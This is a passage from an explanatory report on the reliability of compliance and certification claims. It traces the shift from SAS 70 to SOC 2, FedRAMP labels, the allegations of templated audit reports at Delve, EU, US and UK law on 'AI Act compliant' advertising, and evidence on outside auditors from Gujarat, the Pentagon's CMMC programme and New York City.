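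The old wording remained in use after the audit standards changed. In August 2011, Feigenbaum (2011), a director of security at Google, announced in *Security First* that Google was one of the first big cloud providers "to be certified for compliance to these new audit standards". Feigenbaum presented the audit as a way to assure customers that their data was protected. However, the standard, SSAE 16, was still about financial reporting. Google's auditor may well have examined useful security controls, but customers had to read the report to find out.

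### When a product borrows another product's approval

Google was also in a dispute over a government authorisation. The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) requires a US agency to assess an information system's security and authorise the system before using it. In July 2010 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, authorised Google Apps Premier. Google launched a separate edition, Google Apps for Government, the same month and advertised it as FISMA certified.

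The claim came under scrutiny because of Google's lawsuit against the Department of the Interior for favouring Microsoft's email service. In April 2011 David Howard, a Microsoft lawyer, publicised a court filing in which the Justice Department wrote that the government edition did not appear to have FISMA certification. Google replied that the existing authorisation covered this edition because it was the same system as Premier with extra protections, including the separation of government data from other customers' data.

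David McClure of the GSA partly supported each company at a Senate hearing that month. He confirmed that Premier had passed, but said the GSA was recertifying the product because Google had changed it. Google dropped its lawsuit in September.

Google's argument was reasonable as engineering, since extra protections usually make a product safer. The GSA didn't say that the government edition was insecure. But someone still had to check that the new parts worked and hadn't weakened anything else. Until then, Google could accurately have written that Premier was authorised and that the GSA was reviewing the changes.

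Customers were unlikely to discover the problem from Google's advertising. The problem became public because a competitor had a commercial reason to read the court papers closely, and because the agency that had granted the authorisation could say exactly what it covered.

### What FedRAMP's labels mean

At the end of 2011, the US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could reuse one another's security assessments of cloud services. Unlike SAS 70, FedRAMP has a set of required controls, which are stricter for services where a breach could do more harm. Under its traditional procedure, an independent assessor tests the service and a government body decides whether to accept the risk.

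The programme's terms are easy to confuse. In 2024 they had these meanings:

| Term | What it meant | Had the government authorised the service? |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Ready | An assessor had judged the provider ready for the full process, and FedRAMP had accepted that report | No |
| FedRAMP Authorized | The service had completed the full process | Yes |
| FedRAMP equivalent | A term for services that defence contractors use: an assessor had found that the service met all of FedRAMP's moderate requirements | No |

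A vendor that called itself "FedRAMP Ready" was making a genuine but limited claim. The term "equivalent" was once vaguer, but in a December 2023 memo the Defense Department made clear that a vendor couldn't simply declare itself equivalent. The department was also moving contractors from self-assessment to outside assessment.

FedRAMP's public marketplace lists authorised services by name, so a buyer can check in minutes whether a service is authorised and at what level. Such a list would have made the dispute over Google Apps for Government much shorter. But the buyer still has to check which features the authorisation covers. A start-up that runs its software on an authorised cloud can truthfully say so, even though nobody has assessed the start-up's own code. Each agency must also decide whether the service is safe enough for its own use.

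Full FedRAMP authorization has often been expensive and taken a year or more, which gives vendors a reason to advertise the earlier stages. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced an overhaul called 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence.

### Europe's missing cloud certificate

The EU also planned a common certificate for cloud security. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft in December 2020. Governments then argued over whether the highest level should require protection from foreign laws, which would have made it hard for American providers to qualify. The scheme was still not in force at the end of 2025.

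In the meantime, providers relied on national schemes. France's SecNumCloud is a formal qualification from the state's cybersecurity agency. Germany's C5 catalogue sets criteria for cloud security, and an auditor issues a Type 1 or Type 2 report, much like a SOC 2 report, on whether a provider meets them. A provider that advertises "C5 certification" is therefore repeating the SAS 70 mistake of calling an auditor's report a certification, though C5, unlike SAS 70, has a public list of criteria.

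American companies also began to sell "sovereign" cloud services, although Europe had no agreed definition of the word. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He answered under oath that he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

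### How an auditor should produce a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 fixed the main fault of SAS 70 by giving auditors criteria for security. The provider still decides which of the five subjects to include, describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate.

The auditor, a licensed accountant independent of the provider, then designs tests for those controls, examines the evidence and records the result of each test. For a Type II report, the evidence must show that the controls worked throughout a period, often of several months. The report contains the provider's description and statement, the controls with the auditor's tests and results, and the auditor's overall opinion. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, compares the level of assurance to that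 of a financial audit and points out that SOC 2 "is not a certification". The AICPA had tried to clear up the confusion over SAS 70 fifteen years earlier.

Dozens of software companies now help providers prepare for audits. Their tools can connect to a provider's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves both the provider and the auditor time. But some companies promise a report within weeks or even hours, and refer their customers to a network of audit firms. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), the auditor Terry O'Brien complained of template reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

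The referrals can also weaken the auditor's independence. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one software company may hesitate to fail those clients. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about contracts in which the software company sets the audit fee or the deadline, or charges the auditor for access to evidence. It also warns them against advertising that promises a "clean audit".

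### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve, a start-up that sells this kind of software, in 2023. It promised to use AI agents to do the tedious work of compliance. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* reports that Delve had more than 500 customers at the time of that investment, in July 2025.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those customers accused Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, based the accusation partly on a spreadsheet that had leaked in December 2025, with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. Of the 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, and 259 of those were Type II. DeepDelver searched them for identical text:

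| What the text says | Reports that contain it, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|
| Security software scans devices automatically, and someone reviews the logs | 493 of 494 |
| The company has "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" | 492 of 494 |
| The auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents, because there were none | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| The auditor couldn't test how the company communicates major staff changes, because there were none | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
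| The auditor couldn't test the deletion of departing customers' data, because no customer left | 259 of 259 Type II reports |

The first two rows prove little by themselves, because companies that use the same software may well adopt the same controls and describe them in the same words, including the grammatical mistakes. The last three rows are harder to explain, because they report what happened at each company. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million.

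DeepDelver also reports that some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its system. Someone had apparently typed "g" into most fields of one spreadsheet row, which produced a report on a company called "g". Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number inside.

According to DeepDelver, customers could also accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. DeepDelver's company accepted them, and admits that it kept quiet when Delve's software gave its customers false answers about its security. The company spent about four hours, plus two hours per employee, becoming "compliant", and later spent more than 200 hours doing the work properly.

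The leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could have tested the controls later and rewritten the results. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final versions and says that only the auditor's signature had changed, but it gives examples from only a few companies. DeepDelver also found that an established audit firm had written its own tests and conclusions for one well-known customer, so the accusation doesn't apply equally to every report.

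### Delve's answer

Delve denied the accusations on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that Delve only organises the evidence and provides a draft. It also states that similar wording is normal when companies adopt a standard set of controls, and that the board minutes are templates that customers must correct.

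This is a fair answer to the complaint about shared descriptions, since templates are common in this business. A customer who signs minutes of a meeting that never happened also bears some of the blame. But the response doesn't explain why drafts would contain test results before an auditor had tested anything. That is the most important accusation, because a SOC 2 report is worth paying for only if someone independent has done the testing.

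A later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free new audits and penetration tests, and stopped all automation that interacted with the auditors' work. Kaushik also described the accuser as an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots.

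Even if Kaushik is right about the theft, the reports could still be identical. A hostile source might leave out files that don't fit the story, but DeepDelver published the collection so that others could repeat the searches. None of this shows what Delve's managers intended or what each auditor did.

### What happened afterwards

Investors reacted within weeks. Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Kocalar confirmed Delve had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, said the programme had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and later restored the main one.

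Delve's customers had a harder problem, because many had already shown their reports to their own customers. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that, if the allegations were accurate, hundreds of companies might be relying on reports that didn't reflect real testing. Kaushik wrote that a significant number of customers had accepted the offer of a new audit. DeepDelver's company took down its public security page, where Delve's software had listed controls as completed before the company had done any work.

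Delve itself has so far received less attention from the courts. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance services, links a data breach at the AI training-data company Mercor to Mercor's trust in a compliance start-up. But people whose data leaks will naturally sue the company that held the data, whoever wrote its audit report. The class action the post describes, filed in California on 1 April 2026, is against Mercor and accuses it of failing to maintain basic security.

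The AICPA changed how it checks auditors, without naming Delve. In April it published *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), guidance on business arrangements with software vendors. In May it told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select about five audits led by different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If these are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits break professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers before they inspected firms that do SOC 2 work.

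Peer review addresses a weakness of SOC 2. The reports are confidential, so a customer usually sees only one from each provider, and a report copied from a template can look convincing until someone compares it with another. The leak let people make that comparison. But peer review covers only licensed accountants who are enrolled in it, and Pawlicki notes that some people who sign these reports may not be licensed.

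Technical documentation under the AI Act will also be confidential, and most providers of high-risk systems will write it without an outside auditor. Some will use software that fills in parts of it, such as Klarvo, which pre-fills impact assessments. An authority could request the files of five hiring tools documented with the same software, compare them as the AICPA's reviewers do, and ask the vendors for an explanation if all five reported the same risks.

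## When is a compliance claim unlawful, and who acts against it?

In the EU, ordinary advertising law applies to claims that an AI product complies with the AI Act, as there is no law specifically for them. Advertising law is stricter about claims made to consumers than about claims made to businesses. This favours AI vendors, because most of them, like the seller of the CV-ranking tool, sell to businesses.

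### What a vendor may not tell consumers

The main consumer law is the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It covers advertising for products that people buy for private purposes, such as an AI language tutor or a companion app. Under Article 6, an advertisement is misleading if it contains false information, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every statement in it is correct. Either way, it must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a purchase or other decision that they would not otherwise have made.

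Article 6 expressly covers claims about test results and product approval. Article 7 extends the rule to leaving out information the consumer needs. The maker of a companion app could break both articles by writing "certified" beside the product without mentioning that the certificate covers only the company's management system.

Annex I lists practices that are always unlawful, whether or not they influenced anyone. Several could apply to compliance claims:

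| Always unlawful towards consumers | How an AI vendor might do it |
|---|---|
| Displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation (point 2) | Putting a testing company's seal on an app that the company never checked |
| Claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't (point 4) | Writing "approved by the EU AI Office" |
| Giving the impression that a product can legally be sold when it can't (point 9) | Advertising a banned "nudification" app as legal in the EU |
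| Presenting duties that bind every product in the category as a distinctive feature (point 10a) | Advertising a chatbot as special because it tells users that it is an AI |

Point 10a has applied only since 27 September 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which added it, gives the example of advertising a product as free of a chemical that the law already bans from all such products. Point 10a doesn't cover requirements that apply to only some of the competing products, so it still allows honest claims of early compliance. No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements before December 2027, so one that meets them now differs from its competitors. Even after that date, some older systems will be exempt.

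Under the 2024 directive, even a true claim may count as misleading if it advertises a benefit that is irrelevant and doesn't come from any feature of the product. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) on the new rules gives the example of bottled water advertised as gluten-free. Calling a spam filter "AI Act compliant" looks similar, since the Commission estimated while preparing the Act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. An authority would still have to show that the phrase was likely to influence buyers, which seems plausible if people take it to mean that someone tested the filter.

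Falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct is also on the blacklist. The AI Act has voluntary codes of practice for general-purpose models and for marking AI-generated content, and a court might well count them as codes of conduct. Even a genuine signatory should be careful about claiming compliance on the basis of its signature. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that, according to both codes, following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

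Competitors and organisations with a legitimate interest, such as consumer associations, can challenge an unlawful claim. Each member state decides whether they go to a court or to a public authority. Either can order the company to stop making the claim, even without proof that anyone lost money or that the company meant to deceive.

The court or authority can also require the company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. This power matters a lot for compliance claims because outsiders can rarely see a vendor's technical documentation. A rival that challenges the claim "our training data meet the AI Act's requirements" may not have to prove that the data fall short. If the court demands evidence, the vendor has to produce the documentation it should have had before making the claim.

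### What changes when the buyer is a business

The consumer directive does not give this protection to an employer that buys hiring software, although the Commission notes that member states may extend it to business buyers. The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), on misleading and comparative advertising, covers sales between companies. The European Commission's *Misleading and comparative advertising directive* page describes that directive's rules on misleading advertising as a minimum level of protection.

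Under these rules, advertising is misleading if it is likely to deceive its audience and so affect their economic behaviour or harm a competitor. Courts can demand evidence here too. But there is no blacklist, so someone who challenges an unauthorised quality mark has to show that it was likely to deceive these particular buyers and have one of those effects. That shouldn't be hard if the mark helped the vendor get through a tender, but it is harder if the customer was a large bank whose lawyers knew what the mark was worth.

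National law can go further. Section 5 of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition (UWG) protects other market participants as well as consumers. The Landgericht Düsseldorf's *Urteil vom 20.03.2026, Az. 38 O 181/24* (2026), a regional court judgment that didn't concern compliance claims, states that a statement is misleading if the overall impression it creates in its audience doesn't match the facts. "AI Act ready" could therefore be acceptable in a letter to a bank's compliance department but misleading on a page for small restaurants, whose owners might conclude that they had nothing left to do.

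Competitors and consumer associations can seek an injunction, compensation or confiscation of the proceeds, according to *Avoiding AI-washing*, a guide to German advertising law by the law firm CMS. The guide deals with companies that exaggerate how much AI their products contain, but Section 5 of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition isn't limited to such claims. CMS recommends keeping documents that prove each advertising claim, and expects German consumer organisations to start acting on a larger scale, as they have against greenwashing.

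Competitors are the most likely to act against false claims about business software. They lose sales to such claims and know the products well enough to recognise them, as Microsoft did with Google's government edition. But a competitor that writes "AI Act compliant" on its own website has good reason to keep quiet.

German courts don't seem to have settled how far a company may go with such phrases. A limited search of German sources found no ruling on advertising with "DSGVO-konform" ("GDPR compliant") or on claims of AI Act compliance. Some disputes may have ended without a ruling. A German competitor usually begins with a cease-and-desist notice, which the law firm Heuking (2026) covers in an article on AI Act enforcement, and no judgment is published if the vendor signs a promise to stop.

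### What the AI Act itself penalises

The AI Act regulates what vendors tell authorities more closely than what they tell customers. Under Article 99, a company that gives a national authority or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. If a vendor prints a false error rate in its brochure and repeats it when an authority asks for the figure, this fine applies only to the reply.

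Under Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, the EU's general law on the CE marking, a company may put the marking only on products for which EU law provides it. It also may not use other signs that could mislead people about what the marking means, and member states must act against improper use. The maker of a spam filter therefore can't add a CE marking to show that the filter complies with the AI Act, even if the filter breaks no rule. If a provider wrongly puts the marking on a high-risk system, Article 83 of the AI Act lets the authority order a correction and, if the provider doesn't comply, take the system off the market. Breaches of the Act's duties for high-risk systems can also lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes.

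Article 7 of the Medical Devices Regulation bans advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. It expressly bans claiming that a device has functions it lacks, and it covers claims to hospitals as well as to patients. A device regulator can therefore act if Tandem Health exaggerates what its AI scribe does, because the scribe is a medical device. The AI Act has no such article, so if the vendor of a CV-ranking tool exaggerates what the tool does, its customers and competitors have to rely on advertising and contract law.

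### How marketing can make a product high-risk

A brochure can still cause a vendor legal problems under the AI Act, because promotional material helps determine a product's intended purpose and so its risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads this rule. They were still a draft in September, according to Slaughter and May, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, expected the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, but Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) advises most businesses to treat the draft as a roadmap.

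Under paragraph 12 of the draft, everything the provider publishes about a system counts, including terms of service, contracts, sales material and technical documentation. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. For example, a company might sell a general writing assistant whose terms forbid its use in hiring, while its website features a customer's story about using it to rank 2,000 applicants. On the Commission's reading, the story could outweigh the terms and make the assistant a high-risk system.

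Under the draft, the intended purpose of a tool advertised for almost any use also includes high-risk uses, unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. DLA Piper (2026) instead argues that the customer using a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose, and may take on the provider's duties if that use is high-risk. The two positions are compatible if the vendor has kept high-risk uses out of all its material, but a vendor that advertises its tool for "every HR task" would have trouble blaming the customer.

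The provider isn't responsible for every misuse. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that reasonably foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose. The law firm advises providers not to promote high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

A vendor that advertises its general assistant as "AI Act compliant for recruitment" can bring high-risk duties on itself, because the advertisement shows the authorities that it intends the assistant for recruitment. Once those duties take effect, the vendor would probably need full documentation for Articles 9 to 15. If it has deliberately misclassified the product to avoid them, it is liable to a fine under Article 80.

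### How the United States treats unsupported claims

The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive practices and has used it to protect business customers as well as consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices.

A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If it advertises a particular kind of proof, such as an independent test, it must have that proof. A vendor that claims compliance before collecting the evidence has therefore broken the rule, even if the evidence later supports the claim.

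The FTC has used these rules against several sellers of AI products:

| Company and date of the FTC's announcement | What the company claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision, December 2024 | Its facial recognition was free of gender and racial bias | It lacked the evidence to support this |
| accessiBe, January 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines | The claim was false or unsupported |
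| Workado, April 2025 | Its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate | An independent test on general text found 53% |

All three companies settled. The accessiBe case most resembles a claim of AI Act compliance, since the company promised that its product would make customers compliant with a set of rules. But the accessibility guidelines were already published and contain criteria that an investigator can check on a web page, so the FTC didn't have to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accessibility was.

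In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which it had accused in 2024 of selling a writing tool that could generate false customer reviews. The Trump administration had told the agency to review cases that might burden AI innovation. The case was about what customers could do with the tool, not about false claims by Rytr, so the reversal doesn't mean vendors may now exaggerate. The FTC made its Workado order final in August 2025, under the same administration.

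One of the Privacy Shield cases was against TrueFace.ai, an AI company that sold facial recognition. It advertised itself as certified but, according to the FTC, never finished its application. The proposed settlement barred it from misrepresenting its participation in any privacy or security programme sponsored by a government or a standard-setting group.

Privacy seals in health care resemble today's AI badges even more closely. The US health-privacy law HIPAA has no official certificate of compliance, but companies have put HIPAA seals on their websites. The FTC objected to such seals in its cases against the travel-emergency company SkyMed in 2020 and the online services GoodRx and BetterHelp in 2023. In the SkyMed and BetterHelp cases, it alleged that no government agency or other outside party had reviewed the company's practices for compliance with HIPAA. The FTC could therefore challenge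 what the seal implied without first establishing whether the company had broken HIPAA. The same reasoning would apply to an "AI Act certified" badge that no certifier had issued.

Vendors that sell to the US government face a harsher law. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had falsely told federal agencies that its software met cybersecurity standards, including those of ISO and NIST. The settlement involved no finding of liability, and the government's case didn't depend on an actual security breach. The former Illumina manager who started the lawsuit received $1.9 million of the settlement. Unlike EU advertising law,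 the Act thus gives people who have seen a vendor's internal files a strong incentive to come forward.

### The United Kingdom

British law still resembles the EU's. In sales to consumers, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans false claims of approval and unauthorised use of trust marks. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for such practices without going to court. For sales between businesses, the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit misleading advertising but, much like the EU directive, have no blacklist of specific practices.

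The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the advertising industry's own code, which requires companies to hold evidence for objective claims before publishing them. CMS reports that the ASA has criticised an advertisement for exaggerating what an AI photo-editing app could do. The ASA can get an advertisement changed or withdrawn but can't impose a fine.

### A stricter rule for sustainability labels

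The EU now treats environmental and social labels much more strictly than AI badges. It defines a sustainability label as any voluntary trust mark or quality mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Since 27 September 2026, companies may not show consumers such a label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme.

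The scheme must publish its requirements, develop them with experts and stakeholders, admit any company that meets them, and withdraw the label from companies that stop complying. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company using the label, must monitor compliance. The Commission's *Questions & Answers* adds that the scheme's owner and the third party must be separate legal entities. There was no transition period, so labels that didn't qualify had to be removed or covered, for example with a sticker, even on products already in shops. Germany's implementing bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, adds the new rules to the Act against Unfair Competition (UWG).

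If the EU applied the same rule to AI badges, a badge that a vendor awards itself would be unlawful, even if the product is good. A private mark like Nemko's would need an outside body to do the monitoring if Nemko both owns the scheme and carries out the checks. Buyers could read the criteria before deciding how much to trust the mark.

Some AI badges may already fall under the rule. Under the 2024 directive, social characteristics can include equal treatment, gender equality and inclusion. A "fair AI" seal on a consumer loan app might therefore be a sustainability label, even if the company displaying it doesn't realise it. This is only a possible reading, and it wouldn't help an employer, because the rule covers only what companies show consumers.

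Even a full equivalent for AI would allow weak certification, because each scheme sets its own requirements and the directive fixes no minimum level for them. A scheme could be open, independent and well run, and still certify hiring tools after a very easy bias test.

### Two wordings compared

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool, which holds only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, might advertise the tool as "AI Act certified" or as "designed to meet the AI Act". The lack of standards protects the vendor much more if it uses the second phrase.

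If the vendor writes "AI Act certified" about a CV-ranking tool, a competitor can prove the claim false in December 2026 without testing the software, because no notified body certifies such tools under the Act. The finished standards won't change that. If the vendor sold a similar tool to consumers, the claim would be on the blacklist. In a sale to employers, the competitor must also show that the claim was likely to affect the employers' behaviour or harm a competitor. For an emotion-recognition system, the competitor would have to check whether the vendor has a genuine certificate, since an outside body can issue one for that kind of product.

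"Designed to meet the AI Act" is a statement about how the vendor developed the tool. Even without a standard, a court could still find it false or misleading if the vendor can't produce any design documents, or if the tool keeps no logs at all, since Article 12 requires automatic logging.

The case is much harder if the vendor did the work but a competitor thinks the work was poor. Suppose the vendor tested for bias by swapping gendered words in CVs and found few differences, but never tested how the tool treats older applicants. The competitor may be right that this isn't good enough, but the court would have to decide what the Act's general wording requires of this product, with no cited standard on bias to compare the test with. A finished standard would give experts something to measure the test against, although the vendor could still defend a different method.

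The vendor could also lose because many employers will read "designed to meet" as "meets", and that impression counts under the German test.

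## Do outside assessors make compliance claims more reliable?

Advertising law deals with a false compliance claim after the vendor has made it, and often after someone has bought the product. An outside assessor is supposed to prevent the claim. Evidence from other fields suggests that assessors can do this well if the company they assess doesn't control them and someone re-checks their work. Without those conditions, their reports can be badly wrong.

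### What a claim tells a buyer

A compliance claim is informative only if vendors that don't comply make it less often than vendors that do. Suppose 1,000 companies sell hiring tools and 300 of them comply with the law (all the figures in this example are invented). Of those 300, 90% claim to comply, which gives 270 true claims. Of the other 700, 70% make the same claim, which gives 490 false ones. By Bayes' rule, which Edelman applied to privacy seals, the chance that a vendor making the claim really complies is:

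P(complies | claims) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%

A buyer who sees a vendor's claim of compliance should put the chance that the vendor is compliant only slightly above the 30% they would have assumed without it. If checks cut the share of non-compliant vendors making the claim from 70% to 10%, the chance that a vendor making it is compliant rises to 79%.

Outside assessments can also stop compliant vendors from claiming compliance. If assessments are so expensive or scarce that only 30% of compliant vendors can get one, the figure drops to 56%, and the other 210 have no assessment to show their customers.

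| Invented case | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 270 | 490 | 36% |
| Checks stop most false claims | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| The same checks, but few compliant vendors can get one | 90 | 70 | 56% |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise outside assessments comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI vendor chooses and pays an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier.

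Auditors in the scheme had to requalify every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. Despite these seemingly strict rules, some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

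Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
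- Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, whose auditors didn't expect it.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
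| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | About 66% | About 92% |

The last row is calculated from the study's figures, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. It gives the real figures that correspond to the invented 36% and 79%. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%.

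Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these same firms reported more breaches at the plants under the new rules. The difference therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the new scheme.

More honest reports also led plants to cut average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Part of this drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

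Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Paying for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when the bonus began, but that comparison wasn't part of the randomised design. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. An AI assessor has a harder job than a pollution auditor, who can compare a dust sample with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

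### The Pentagon's contractors

The Pentagon tried to move its contractors from self-assessment to outside assessment, but there were too few assessors. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 the first Trump administration created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, the program made contractors prove that they met the existing security requirements and added no new ones.

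Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, reports that audits and security incidents had shown that self-assessment wasn't producing enough security. Eric Rockwell, who heads a firm that earns money from outside assessments, told Alspach that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". "Everybody" is surely an exaggeration, but a perfect score means little if contractors with poor security report it about as often as those with good security.

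The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in contracts in November 2025. From 10 November 2026, many contractors would also have needed an assessment by an approved outside firm. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that requirement. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames the cost, which it says was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

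Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment and only about 100 assessors were available to do them. Even over three years, each assessor would have had to finish nearly one company a day. She put the cost to small and medium-sized businesses at more than $7 billion a year. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

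Only some of these costs count against outside assessment. The contractors were already required to have the security controls, so a firm that needs to buy many of them before an assessment had probably overrated itself. But DefenseScoop notes that the main hurdle is often changing a company's internal processes so that it can prove compliance. A small firm with good security could lose a contract because it can't afford to prove its compliance, like the compliant vendors in the last row of the invented example.

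The suspension also required officials to remove the outside-assessment requirements from new tenders, and from existing contracts when these next came up for changes (Byte Back, 2026). In the meantime, the department relies on self-assessments and selected government checks.

The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the responses came from contractors, who would have had to pay for the assessments. In July the department hadn't ruled out cancelling the programme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems.

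A contractor's own score therefore matters more than it would have under the original plan. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two August industry surveys that suggest contractors were becoming more confident in their compliance while their evidence for it lagged.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside checks on AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American employers often treat a ratio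 below 0.8 as a warning because it can suggest unlawful discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study explains why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit report were breaking the law.

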